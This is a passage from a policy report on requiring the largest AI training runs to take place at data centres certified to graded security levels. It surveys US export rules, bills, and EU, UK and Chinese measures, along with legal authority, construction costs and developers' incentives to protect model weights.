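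The thresholds would still affect how easily the regulator could find a run. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, the roughly 4,000 chips needed in two years would draw about 3.4 megawatts instead of 27. A satellite search could not pick out such a site from thousands of ordinary data centres. Lowering the threshold would therefore make Salvador's shallow problem much harder.

### Training runs spread over several sites

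Developers already train large models in more than one data centre. Google's 2023 technical report on Gemini describes training Gemini Ultra across several data centres. *Certified Safe* describes that model as probably the largest of its time by training compute. OpenAI has said that it trained GPT-4.5, released in 2025, across multiple data centres. Guo and Tomlinson note that Microsoft has since connected distant sites to train large models across them.

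Training over the ordinary internet is also possible, but on a much smaller scale. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on computers spread across three continents. That run used roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of Salvador's threshold. For now, a regulator should worry more about big companies that link their own campuses than about loose networks of volunteers.

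When a model is trained across several sites, each site usually holds a complete copy and trains it on different data. The sites regularly exchange their changes to keep the copies identical. Every site would therefore need the tier the model requires. The traffic between sites is as sensitive as the model itself, so the regulator would also have to assess the equipment and staff that handle the links. If one site lost its tier during the run, the developer would have to remove the weights from that site and either continue with the others or pause.

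A developer could divide the model so that no site holds all of it. A thief would then need to break into several sites to steal the whole model, and a regulator might reasonably accept slightly less protection at each. But dividing a model this way usually means sending more data between sites. Checkpoints would also have to be stored in parts, or a thief could take the whole model from one backup server.

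The regulator would also have to count the computing used for each training run rather than in each building. Two sites might each perform 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold, for a run whose total is above it. The developer knows the total, so it should have to declare it, with the providers' records as a check.

### Where the weights go after training

A hardened training site protects a finished model only while all the copies stay there. To serve customers, the developer copies the weights to other data centres, often in several regions and with different kinds of chip. Jang points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic trains and runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, each with its own security design, and that the least secure design determines how well the weights are protected.

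The number of sites alone makes this stage riskier. Suppose, using invented figures, that thieves have a 1 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from any one site. With 30 sites, the yearly chance of a theft somewhere is about 26 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰), if the risks are independent. They may not be, because a flaw in software shared by all the sites could expose every copy at once.

*Certified Safe* suggests putting the security requirements for these sites in a "model deployment card", which would also state how the developer may release the model. Inspectors would continue to visit, more often for riskier models, and could suspend or revoke the certification. But Salvador expects covert use inside the company to be a "deep" problem. A developer could secretly copy a new model and let its engineers use it before the regulator approved it. An accurate list of copies, which inspectors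 could compare with the site's own records, would help against both covert use and theft.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out how to protect a finished model against the most capable states. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. The report proposes special sites built to SL5 and divided into strictly separated parts. Data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction, would control the connections. Engineers would keep the hardware and software as simple as possible and use mathematical proofs to check that the most critical parts behave as specified.

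RAND believes operators can build such a site today with proven technology. In 2024 it considered SL5 impossible, and according to the SL5 Standard, current accelerators still lack important features. RAND is probably more optimistic about these sites because inference is easier to isolate than training. A training site needs constant code changes and frequent access by researchers, whereas these sites would run fixed software with few connections and little physical access. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps, so the plan has yet to be tested in construction.

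The same restrictions make the design unsuitable for most customers. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An intelligence agency might accept a model that rarely changes and can't browse the web, but a company selling a chatbot to millions of people could not.

Confidential computing, the sealed-off processing that RAND lists for SL4, is a more realistic option for commercial sites. The security company Irregular presents it as one part of a system for protecting models with dangerous capabilities. However, hardware support is uneven, and Google's chips did not offer it when Jang wrote. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also doubts that it can withstand every method of attack available to a state.

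A regulator should therefore choose the training tier and the serving tier together. If a model needs SL5 during training but the developer will serve it from SL3 sites, capable attackers can wait and steal it after launch. The higher tier would still protect the model while officials decide whether to release it. It would be much more useful for models that developers use only internally or supply to a few government customers.

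### Does hardening matter if open models are close behind?

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. If these models match the best closed ones within a few months, a thief who steals a closed model gains only a few months' head start. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average. A hardened site takes years to plan, so critics can fairly ask whether protecting such a short lead justifies the expense.

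Hardened sites can't keep a dangerous ability secret permanently when other developers, some in countries outside the scheme, reach the same ability independently and publish the weights. Site security also doesn't stop competitors from distilling a closed model that they can use as paying customers.

A lead of months can still be valuable if defenders use it. The developer of a model that finds software flaws could give trusted companies early access so that they can repair their systems before attackers have a comparable model. A short delay helps less against biological weapons, because vaccines and other defences usually take longer to prepare. But a government might still use the time to tighten checks on orders for dangerous genetic material.

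A state that can steal one model may be able to steal later ones too. It could then stay at the frontier permanently without paying for the research, whereas a competitor that waited for open models would always be some months behind. Hardening would protect the lead of every future model as well as the current one. The lag can also vary widely between abilities, which an average doesn't show, and comparisons of public models leave out any stronger unreleased ones.

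The open-weight objection therefore supports limiting hardening more than abandoning it. Once someone has published a model with comparable dangerous abilities, the developer of the older closed model could apply to move it to a lower tier, which would free space at the hardened site. The regulator would have to compare the particular abilities that justified the protection, because an open model might match a closed one at programming but be far worse at biology.

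A developer that plans to publish its own weights would still need to keep them secure from the start, even if it argues that it has no secret to protect. The regulator may find during testing that the model is too dangerous to release.

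## Government rules that already attach conditions to AI data centres

No government has adopted Salvador's scheme, but several have written rules that contain parts of it. The closest are American export rules for data centres abroad. Inside the United States, a company that owns its chips can still train a model of any size without federal approval of the data centre. The table lists the main US measures that apply to data centres.

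| Measure | Sites covered | Limit on training | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Clusters of at least 10²⁰ FLOP/s | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Approved data centres abroad (October 2024) | Foreign sites named in an approval | None fixed | Uncertain, probably abolished |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI bill (December 2024) | Clusters of at least 10²⁰ FLOP/s | None | Lapsed |
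| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Mainly foreign sites with advanced US chips | Yes, by country and customer | Never enforced, mostly rescinded |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | Sites serving companies from China and other embargoed countries | Indirect, through access to chips | In force |
| S.5054 (July 2026) | Sites with power demand of 25 MW or more | None | Pending |

### The reporting line of 10²⁰ operations per second

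President Biden's 2023 executive order set the first federal reporting threshold for large AI sites. It required anyone with a computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power if the cluster was in a single data centre, had a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s and had internal links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP also had to describe how they protected the training run and the weights from sophisticated attackers.

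The order set no minimum level of protection and gave no official the power to refuse a training run. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. President Trump had already repealed the order when DLA Piper's *Commerce Department unveils new rules on responsible diffusion of artificial intelligence technology* appeared in January 2025.

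A Senate bill had meanwhile reused the threshold. The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have required the owner of a covered data centre to report only its location and the owner's name. The order also required the site's computing power.

The bill placed its security duties on developers, even where another company owned the data centre. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would have written or chosen standards to protect model weights, and developers would have had to follow them and report on their compliance. A new office in the Commerce Department could have devised ways to verify those reports, which might have led to inspections.

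The new office could also have banned the release of a model after a 90-day review if the model posed poorly controlled biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber risks. Knowingly releasing a banned model would have carried up to ten years in prison. The bill did not let the office stop a training run. Its definition of a covered model included being "accessible to users in the United States", which is hard to apply to a model still in training. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

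The order and the bill also counted "integer or floating-point" operations without specifying how long the numbers were, so the same site could be above the compute threshold on 8-bit numbers and below it on 16-bit ones. US export rules avoid this problem by using total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

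### Approved data centres abroad

In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, created something close to a site certificate. Suppliers normally needed a licence to send advanced chips to many countries. Under the new programme (Federal Register, 2024), BIS could approve an operator and its named data centres in advance, and suppliers could then ship chips there without a licence for each shipment.

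An applicant had to describe its guards, access rules, network design, staff checks, suppliers and compliance with NIST standards. It also had to list current and potential customers and say how much computing each type of use would need. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments reviewed the application together. They considered whether the host government had given assurances about safe use, which addresses the legal risk that Brookings describes.

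If the officials agreed, BIS sent a letter of approval with conditions suited to that operator's risks. The operator had to accept on-site reviews by US officials and promptly report any material change. It also had to report twice a year which chips it had, how it was using them and who its customers were. BIS could suspend or revoke all or part of an approval.

The programme also let an operator move its chips within a country only to another of its own approved sites. Salvador's plan has no equivalent rule on transfers. A training regulator could apply one to checkpoints, allowing a developer to move them only to a site with a high enough tier.

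The programme is a limited model for tiers, though. Its main purpose was to keep chips and computing power away from hostile states, and it did not grade how well operators protected model weights from theft. It set no general limit on training. It was also optional, because an operator that did not get approval could still apply for ordinary licences. BIS expected about ten applications, so the programme would have been a small test of whether officials can judge data centres quickly.

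### The security conditions of January 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration rewrote the programme as part of the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS (2025) divided approvals into two kinds. A company headquartered in the United States or one of 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could apply for universal approval and build in most of the world. Other companies could apply for national approval, one country at a time.

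Universal approval was closer to a company licence than to a site certificate. Once approved, a company only had to notify BIS 180 days before chips arrived at a data centre in a new location. The company promised that the building would meet the security conditions, and an outside assessor checked this every year.

Those conditions are the most detailed that any US rule has set for AI sites. In the text that BIS published, an approved operator had to:

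- meet NIST's SP 800-53 controls at the level of FedRAMP High, plus nine named controls
- obtain a yearly attestation from an assessor that had already certified a cloud company at that grade
- keep windows out of the server area, and have either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response
- store the weights of controlled models on devices that no other organisation used
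- exclude people who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services from unescorted access, and run a programme to detect insider threats
- cut its dependence on advanced chips and network equipment from Chinese companies, and track chips in transit.

The operator also had to limit how fast data could leave along each route to the weights. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights in six months or less, the operator had to restrict it to narrow functions, such as answering users' requests. The SL5 Standard later proposed a similar cap enforced by hardware, whereas BIS let the operator choose the method.

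RAND lists FedRAMP High among the outside standards for SL4, but a site that met the BIS conditions could still be well below SL4 because BIS did not require confidential computing or four independent layers of security. The conditions were demanding for a commercial data centre, but they were the same for every approved site, whatever it trained.

### Size caps

The rule limited how much computing power could leave the United States and its partners. These are the main fixed caps in the final text, converted to H100 chips.

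| Cap | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders in a year, without a licence | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| One country's licensed imports, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| One company with national approval, per country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same company, late 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

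The country cap applied to all countries except the 18 partners and the embargoed countries. It could double if a government gave the United States security assurances, and chips at nationally approved sites did not count towards it. With approval, a single company could have had more than six times as many chips in a country by 2027 as all unapproved buyers there combined.

Companies with universal approval could place no more than 25 per cent of their total AI computing power outside the partner countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one non-partner country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A US company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put up to 70,000 in, say, Brazil.

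None of these caps would have prevented a covered run. At 40 per cent utilisation, 50,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days. The 70,000 chips in Brazil would need about 41 days. The caps did address the concern Brookings raised about depending too heavily on one foreign country.

### Limits on training and on storing weights

BIS limited training directly. The rule created an export classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of advanced models. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) describes it as a control on certain closed-weight models. The starting threshold was 10²⁶ operations, the same as Salvador's. Approved operators needed permission from BIS to train such a model, even in part, outside the United States and its partners, or to rent out computing for such training to a customer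 headquartered outside those countries.

This is the closest any US rule has come to a Training Authorization. But whether permission was needed depended on the country and where the customer was headquartered, and the rule did not require a better protected building as models became more capable. An American company could have trained the same model for itself at a poorly guarded site in Texas without permission.

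The limits on storage are a more useful precedent for a tiered scheme than the training limit, because they linked a site's security to what it could hold. An approved operator could keep controlled weights in a partner country. In most other countries, it could keep them only at a facility that was owned or operated by a company from the United States or a partner country, and that met the rules on baseline security, AI-specific security and staff. A facility's size did not exempt it from these rules.

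Two exceptions would have weakened the controls. One would have let approved operators fine-tune a controlled model anywhere they had approval, provided the fine-tuning used no more than 25 per cent of the operations in its original training. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that allowed a further 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer might have fitted its reinforcement learning, possibly the most dangerous stage of training, within this limit.

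The other exception covered any model trained with less computing than was needed to match the capability of the best open model. Each stronger open release would therefore have raised the threshold and freed some closed models from control. The exception followed the logic of the open-weight objection, but it measured capability with general benchmarks, which could miss a closed model's unusual skill in one dangerous field.

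### What became of the rule

Most of the requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, and BIS gave operators until January 2026 to meet the three main security paragraphs. On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule (Baker Botts, *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework*, 2025). BIS told its officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025), so nobody learned how many data centres could have met the requirements.

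The rule formally remained in the federal code for another 18 months, and a copy of the code at CustomsMobile still contained the security conditions in August 2026. BIS rescinded most of the rule, including the classification for model weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The status of the original programme of approved data centres, which predates the AI Diffusion Rule, is less certain. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports that BIS removed the data centre approvals from the code altogether. His article is an investment newsletter, and the law firms' alerts do not clearly confirm the removal.

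The replacement has a different aim, which BIS (2026) describes as stopping restricted countries from using American chips remotely, through data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying US-headquartered companies if the exporter files reports.

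The new threshold is very low for frontier training. It equals about 760 H100s, which would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. The rule can therefore cover many smaller experiments that fall below a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. However, the licence depends on who the customer is, and the rule does not appear to set a standard for protecting the building.

Two details of the BIS rule would be useful in a training scheme. BIS counts "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a unified whole, together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between buildings. The control also applies if an operator later changes how it uses the chips. A site that began by serving a harmless model would need a licence before it provided a restricted customer with enough computing to reach the threshold.

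### High-security sites inside the United States

For domestic sites, the government has mostly set conditions as a landlord and customer. In January 2025 President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which offered federal land for AI data centres. Leaseholders would have had to follow cyber, physical and supply-chain security guidelines that also protected model weights on the site. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 but continued to offer federal land for data centres.

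In the same month, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. It calls for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use that can resist attacks by the most determined and capable states. That description resembles RAND's SL5. It also calls for the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST to write technical standards for these sites, and NIST's draft SP 800-239 is an early step. The plan is a policy document and places no duty on companies that train commercial models.

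Congress's annual defence act for the 2025 financial year gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a statutory AI Security Center, which writes guidance on attacks against AI systems. Section 1513 of the 2026 act directs the Defense Department to develop physical and cyber security requirements for companies that supply or host its AI. The department is to focus on the most capable systems, because attackers are most likely to want them.

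Section 1513 could lead to something like security tiers, since the strictest requirements would apply to the most capable models. But it can bind a company only through its contracts with the department, so a developer could keep its government models at a hardened site and train its next commercial model at an ordinary one.

States can regulate private developers directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering. The law lets each developer choose its level of protection, so a developer could comply while describing fairly modest security.

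### The federal measures of 2026

Executive Order 14409, from June, invites developers to submit models for cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes this as voluntary. The arrangement covers finished models and does not appear to set any conditions for the sites that train them.

That month the Commerce Department used its older export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This was a far stronger step than requesting voluntary tests, but it also concerned access to models. No related condition on Anthropic's data centres is publicly known.

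The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in September. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls, which could include site security, are due by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, so an auditor who found a badly protected data centre could not close it.

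Senator Mark Warner's S.5061, introduced in July, would require developers to give the NSA each covered model, including the weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before its release. The NSA could share advice but could not block the release. Companies that refused access would face fines of at least $100,000 a day, according to King & Spalding. The bill would not regulate training sites, although the NSA's copy of the weights would need protection as good as the developer's.

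His other bill, S.5054, applies to data centres themselves, but for environmental and tax reasons. Any data centre with a power demand of 25 MW or more would have to report its electricity and water use, backup power and distance from neighbouring property. New sites would report 180 days before opening, and all sites would report annually. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency would publish the annual reports.

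A site that can complete a covered run alone in 90 days draws roughly 27 MW, so the public list would show a training regulator most such sites. The reports would also give the regulator early notice of construction, and knowingly false ones would be subject to fines of up to $100,000 a day.

The disclosures required by the bill would also help saboteurs. They include the source of a site's water, the type and capacity of its backup power, and the amount of fuel it stores. Someone planning to disable the site could use these details to choose a target and estimate how long the site could run without outside supplies. The bill would cancel confidentiality clauses that restrict these disclosures. An AI regulator would want to keep much of this information secret at a hardened site.

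Satellite images and planning records already show a site's location and rough size, so keeping those secret would achieve little. Congress could make yearly totals for power and water public, since these matter most to neighbours, and restrict details of fuel, backup systems and supply lines to officials. Independent researchers would then lose some of the evidence they need to check an operator's environmental claims.

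S.5054 also sets a precedent for site certification. Owners of AI data centres would generally lose a valuable tax deduction unless the building earned a Gold or Platinum certificate under LEED, a private green-building scheme, or met an equivalent standard. Congress could offer the same deduction for buildings certified at SL4, which would reward hardening without forbidding anyone to train. King & Spalding doubt that either of Warner's bills will pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

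### The European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The EU has the broadest binding rule. Article 55 of its AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

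The Act does not certify sites or require developers to get permission to train. An official Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, asks them to name the attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. This is RAND's approach without fixed levels. Each developer chooses its own target above this minimum and does not need to have the building inspected before training.

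The UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This gave them more official support in emergencies but created no security tier. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would require most data centres of 1 MW or more to manage security risks and report serious incidents. The threshold would be 10 MW for a site that a company runs only for its own use. Both thresholds are based on electrical capacity, so a data centre covered by the bill would have the same duties whether it stored bank records or trained a frontier model.

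China's 2007 *Administrative Measures for the Graded Protection of Information Security* require operators to place each computer system in one of five levels according to the harm that damage to it would cause. Operators must register systems at level 2 and above with the police. Level 3 systems need an assessment at least once a year and level 4 systems every six months. Salvador's scheme needs an official scale of this kind, although China's levels are based on the harm a breach would cause and RAND's on the attacker's capability.

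The Chinese levels apply to all kinds of information systems and are not a licence to train AI. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI regulate training data and require security assessments for some public services, but they do not restrict the training of powerful models to data centres at a particular level.

### Which US powers could support a training gate

A training gate is a legal requirement to obtain permission before a training run starts. The US government could create part of one under its existing powers, mainly for data centres abroad.

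Export control is the strongest of these powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate the export and re-export of American technology and its transfer within a foreign country. BIS could refuse to license advanced chips for a foreign site unless the site reached a stated security tier, and could limit what the operator trained there. BIS wrote the AI Diffusion Rule on this basis. It can make such rules without the usual advance notice and public comment, which is useful in an emergency but also lets the next administration undo them just as quickly.

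The same law is poorly suited to regulating a site in Virginia where an American company trains a model for itself, because nothing leaves the country. It has mostly not covered selling computing power to foreigners either. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its rules did not apply to providing computing capacity over a network. The November rule only narrowed that position, by requiring licences for chips when the exporter knows about certain remote uses.

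BIS can go somewhat further where it has evidence of a dangerous purpose. According to another Wiley alert, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, under BIS's May 2025 policy on chips used to train AI, a licence may be necessary if someone knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. The policy also advises exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 MW. These controls could stop a particular suspicious training run, but they could not support a general requirement that developers who intend no harm get permission to train.

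The government could use the Defense Production Act to restore mandatory reports on large computing clusters and their security, which the 2023 executive order required. It could also use the Act to make suppliers fill a hardened site's orders for electrical transformers before other customers' orders. Using the Act to forbid private training would be much more open to legal challenge, because the power to collect information does not include a power to license. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

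The government could use contracts and leases to require SL4 or SL5 for models it buys, or for data centres on its land. It could inspect those sites because the companies would have agreed to inspections. If government business became valuable enough, developers might use hardened sites for all their training. A developer that considered the rules too expensive could still decline the contract and build on private land.

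The US government can review some foreign investments in American companies and restrict transactions involving technology from hostile states. These powers could cover part of a data centre's ownership and supply chain, for example by keeping out a Chinese supplier, but they would not establish whether an American owner had protected the model weights from everyone else.

A general requirement to get permission before private AI training in the United States would almost certainly need a new statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political importance. A power to stop the largest AI projects would probably need such authority. The FAA already has it for production certificates, because federal law expressly tells the agency to issue them and to inspect before it does so.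 The FRONTIER Act would provide a power to intervene during development, which differs from requiring permission at the start.

The statute would also have to authorise inspections. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry. But the Court allows inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries if the law limits when and how officials may search. Congress could write those limits for data centres, or make consent to unannounced visits a condition of the certificate. Otherwise, an operator could turn away a surprise inspector and correct any violations before the warrant arrived.

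## Cost, construction time and effects on competition

A rule that required developers to train the most capable models at hardened sites would cost them money and slow their work, and some might have to wait for a place to train. There is little public evidence on how large the costs and delays would be, so parts of the case for and against such a rule depend on rough calculations.

### What protection adds to the price of a site

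Only one public cost figure for SL5 sites appears to exist. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities, owned by the government and run with private partners, would need "tens of billions" in funding, but gives no breakdown and does not say how many sites this covers or how large they would be.

| Level | Extra cost of the site | Extra building time | Effect on researchers' productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
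| SL3 | No known public figure | No known public figure | No known public figure |
| SL4 | No known public figure | No known public figure | No known public figure |
| SL5 | "Tens of billions" in total, not the addition | Target date of 2028 or 2029, but no figure for the addition | No known public figure |

Much of Nevo's total may be money that the industry would spend anyway. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, put the capital cost of an ordinary AI data centre in 2024 at about $45,000 per H100 chip. At that price, a site with 500,000 chips costs $22.5 billion without special protection.

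Hardening a building probably adds a fairly small share to the total cost, because most of the money goes on computing equipment. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, puts the equipment's share at 70 to 80 per cent. A site with 100,000 H100s would cost $4.5 billion, of which $0.9 billion to $1.35 billion would pay for everything else, such as construction, power and cooling. If hardening raised this part by half, which is an invented figure, the developer would pay an extra $450 million to $675 million, or 10 to 15 per cent of the total. Over a building life of 15 years, that is $30 million to $45 million a year before interest. This estimate leaves out guards, staff screening and any higher price for secure chips.

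Delay could cost as much as the walls and shielding. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre and found that opening a year late would cost its owner about $543 million, which is more than the owner would lose if the price of electricity doubled. A three-month delay would cost about $178 million. They warn that such estimates depend on contestable assumptions, and their example is smaller than a frontier training site. But the figures suggest that a regulator could reduce the burden more by approving plans quickly than by relaxing the shielding rules.

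The effect on researchers is the hardest to estimate. The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, bans interactive coding inside Weight Enclaves, where engineers may run only tested and signed code. If a project needed 40 changes in succession and each waited one working day for approval, it would take eight weeks longer. Researchers could avoid some of the delay by experimenting elsewhere on the SL5 Network. MATS's page for prospective researchers, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, lists measuring productivity on an isolated network and designing cheaper secure systems among the work the Task Force still has to do.

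### New buildings and existing ones

These figures are all for new sites. There appears to be no public estimate for converting an existing site, and Nevo recommends that the government study which existing facilities it could convert.

At a working data centre, rebuilding the halls is much harder than screening staff, hiring guards or restricting access to the weights. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, recommend first identifying the losses a site must prevent, then designing the site to prevent them, including how people and materials move through the building. An operator converting an old site can no longer make many of those design choices.

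Closing a working site is also more expensive than opening a new one late. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with recent chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Closing it for three months would lose almost $600 million in revenue, compared with their estimate of $178 million in lost value for a three-month delay before opening. Revenue and lost value are not strictly comparable, but a late opening mostly postpones income, and the owner may not have paid for the chips yet. When a working site closes, its chips age without bringing in any income. An operator could reduce the loss by converting one hall at a time.

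OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is the closest example to a real test of converting a research environment quickly, although the company was changing its software and networks rather than its buildings.

It might be cheaper to build ordinary sites that an operator could upgrade later. The builder could leave room for shielding, lay protected conduits and keep one hall physically separate, without yet working under SL5 rules. Nevo favours this approach because it would let the country raise security quickly later without slowing research now. Nevo would start with small pilot sites that run finished models but do not pretrain new ones. RAND thinks operators can already build highly secure sites for running models, so these pilots look more achievable than an SL5 training site.

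### Decisions that come before the models

To have an SL5 site ready by the Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029, developers must make some decisions now. The table works backwards from an opening date at the end of 2028.

| Decision | Time needed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the accelerators | Several years before delivery | Probably already past, unless suitable designs are under way |
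| Large electrical transformers | Over two years on average in North America, up to five | Before the end of 2026 |
| Main permits and a confirmed power supply | About 24 months before a typical US site first operates | End of 2026 |
| Switch to SL5 working | Six months, if everything else is ready | Middle of 2028 |

The construction and transformer times come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Their 24 months exclude the search for land, early planning and roughly a year for the site to reach full capacity. Their figures are for ordinary data centres, so an SL5 site could well take longer. If the site opens at the end of 2029, there is another year for each decision.

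Builders would have to commit to a design before the federal rules are settled, since NIST has published only a draft analysis of AI data centre security. A builder who guessed wrong might have to rebuild a finished hall. A regulator could reduce that risk by publishing the construction rules first and promising to accept, for a fixed number of years, sites that follow them.

*Certified Safe* describes frontier AI as an industry in which no lead lasts longer than a year, so at least two generations of models are likely to appear between a site's approval and its opening. If the record for a single site's computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months, it will be almost eleven times higher after 24 months. A hardened site designed to match today's largest could therefore be too small for the leading training runs of 2028, so its owner would need spare land and power.

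### Why firms may spend too little

A developer that protects its models pays the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to the public and other companies. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in an AI system for use in a future war. The backdoor wouldn't reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little commercial reason to pay to find it.

If hardening delays a developer by two months, that developer falls two months behind any competitor that doesn't harden, but a delay shared equally by all developers leaves none of them behind. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), warns that developers may be discouraged from investing in security when they believe their competitors are not doing so.

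One firm's spending also protects the public less when other firms have similar models. Suppose three developers have equally dangerous models, and thieves have an independent 10 per cent chance of stealing each one. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is 27 per cent. If hardening cuts the risk at one developer to 2 per cent, the overall chance falls only to about 21 per cent:

1 − (0.98 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 21 per cent

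If all three harden their sites, it falls to about 6 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they show why a firm acting alone could spend a great deal without making the public much safer.

Leading developers have some reason to invest in security without a rule. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that they have valuable secrets, reputations to protect and enough money to hire good security staff. A recognised standard would strengthen these incentives, and IAPS argues that it would let companies prove their security to investors, insurers and customers. These incentives may be enough for developers to reach SL3, but are much less likely to persuade them to pay for SL5.

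### Making protection compulsory

The most direct remedy is to require every developer of sufficiently dangerous models to meet the same standard. Mitch and colleagues compare this requirement with three weaker arrangements, drawing on 17 interviews and seven US security schemes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care.

| Arrangement | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
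|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory government standards | High | High | High |
| Security conditions for federal customers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and the table converts their score for minimising the burden into the size of the burden. They still show the central difficulty, that the arrangement most likely to stop a capable state is also the most expensive for developers.

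A mandate would remove the disadvantage of being the only careful company, but only among the companies it covers. Mitch and colleagues point out that strict rules could slow even well-resourced American developers and help competitors in countries such as China. They also recommend matching the requirements to each company's risk and capacity. For site certification, that would mean requiring SL4 or SL5 for only a few models and much less for the rest.

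Developers also need not bear the whole cost of a mandate. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends public investment in measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. The government could, for example, pay for the protections a site needs only against attacks by states. Gekker and several co-authors work for Irregular, a security company that discloses it could profit from the recommendations, though RAND had the paper independently peer-reviewed.

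### Trading faster construction for security

The Institute for Progress proposes to reward security instead of requiring it. The government would set up Special Compute Zones, regions of the United States where developers could quickly build clusters of at least five gigawatts, about four times the power supply for computing at Colossus 2 in November 2026. The government would speed up permits and help finance new power plants. In return, developers would promise to protect their technology against capable states.

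In *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Fist sets out how officials could do this. They would look for federal land, old coal sites and places with existing nuclear power, and use the Defense Production Act to move orders for turbines and transformers to the front of suppliers' queues. Government loans would come with security conditions. Officials would also help write the security specifications, screen staff, track equipment in transit and test the sites' defences by attacking them. Private companies would struggle to provide some of this alone, particularly intelligence about foreign spies.

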